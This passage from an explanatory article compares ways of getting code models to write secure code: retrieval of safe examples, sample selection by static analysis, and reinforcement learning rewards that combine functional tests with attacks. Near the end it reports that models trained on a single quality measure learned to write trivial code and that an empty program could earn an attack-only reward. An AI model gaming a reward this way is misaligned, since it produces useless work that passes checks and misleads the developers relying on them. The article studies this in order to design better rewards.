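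SecCoder, an older method, retrieves the most similar safe program. In Shi and Zhang's tests, it lowered the score by about one point on average. In the Copilot study, by contrast, one safe SQL function above the request eliminated the vulnerable suggestions. The Copilot example probably worked better because it showed exactly the call that the next function needed, while a retrieved program may share the task's subject but not its security risk. Shi and Zhang also found that unrelated code in an example distracted the model. A safe helper in the project is therefore likely to be more useful to developers than a large collection of secure programs.

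Much of the benefit of retrieval may come from reminding the model of what it already knows, though retrieval could also supply missing knowledge. On CWEval, BRACE reached 69.6% without any example code, compared with 64.7% for RESCUE. RESCUE did better with one of the six models, Gemma 4 31B, because more of the programs generated with RESCUE worked.

A still simpler alternative is to generate several programs and keep the one that ranks best, mainly by static analysis. Using Gemma 4 31B, Kadam compared this with 66 published techniques for improving code quality, including security. Only one technique was clearly better at its main goal, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 were worse. The security techniques reduced warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that were both working and secure. Choosing among samples adds no knowledge, so it wouldn't have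 helped with the ten unsafe versions of `log_message`.

### Rewards that include attacks

Reinforcement learning could change the habit itself if the reward depended on attacks as well as functional tests. The two have to be combined:

| Program | Functional tests only | Attacks only | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe `log_message` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe `log_message` | 1 | 1 | 1 |

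A model could easily earn a reward for resisting attacks by writing an empty program. Kadam's review found that some models trained on a single automatic measure of quality did learn to write trivial code.

Even the combined reward works only if the model sometimes writes a safe program. If a model writes a safe log function in 1% of its attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing at least one, since $1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$. If it never writes one, it learns nothing about that task from the reward. Developers could name the weakness while the model generates its training programs, then train it to write the safe ones without the hint. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this would produce plenty of safe examples, but none of these studies tried it. This training also wouldn't teach a model to hide children's loans from volunteers. The library would have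 to write that rule where the model can read it, and test that the code follows it.
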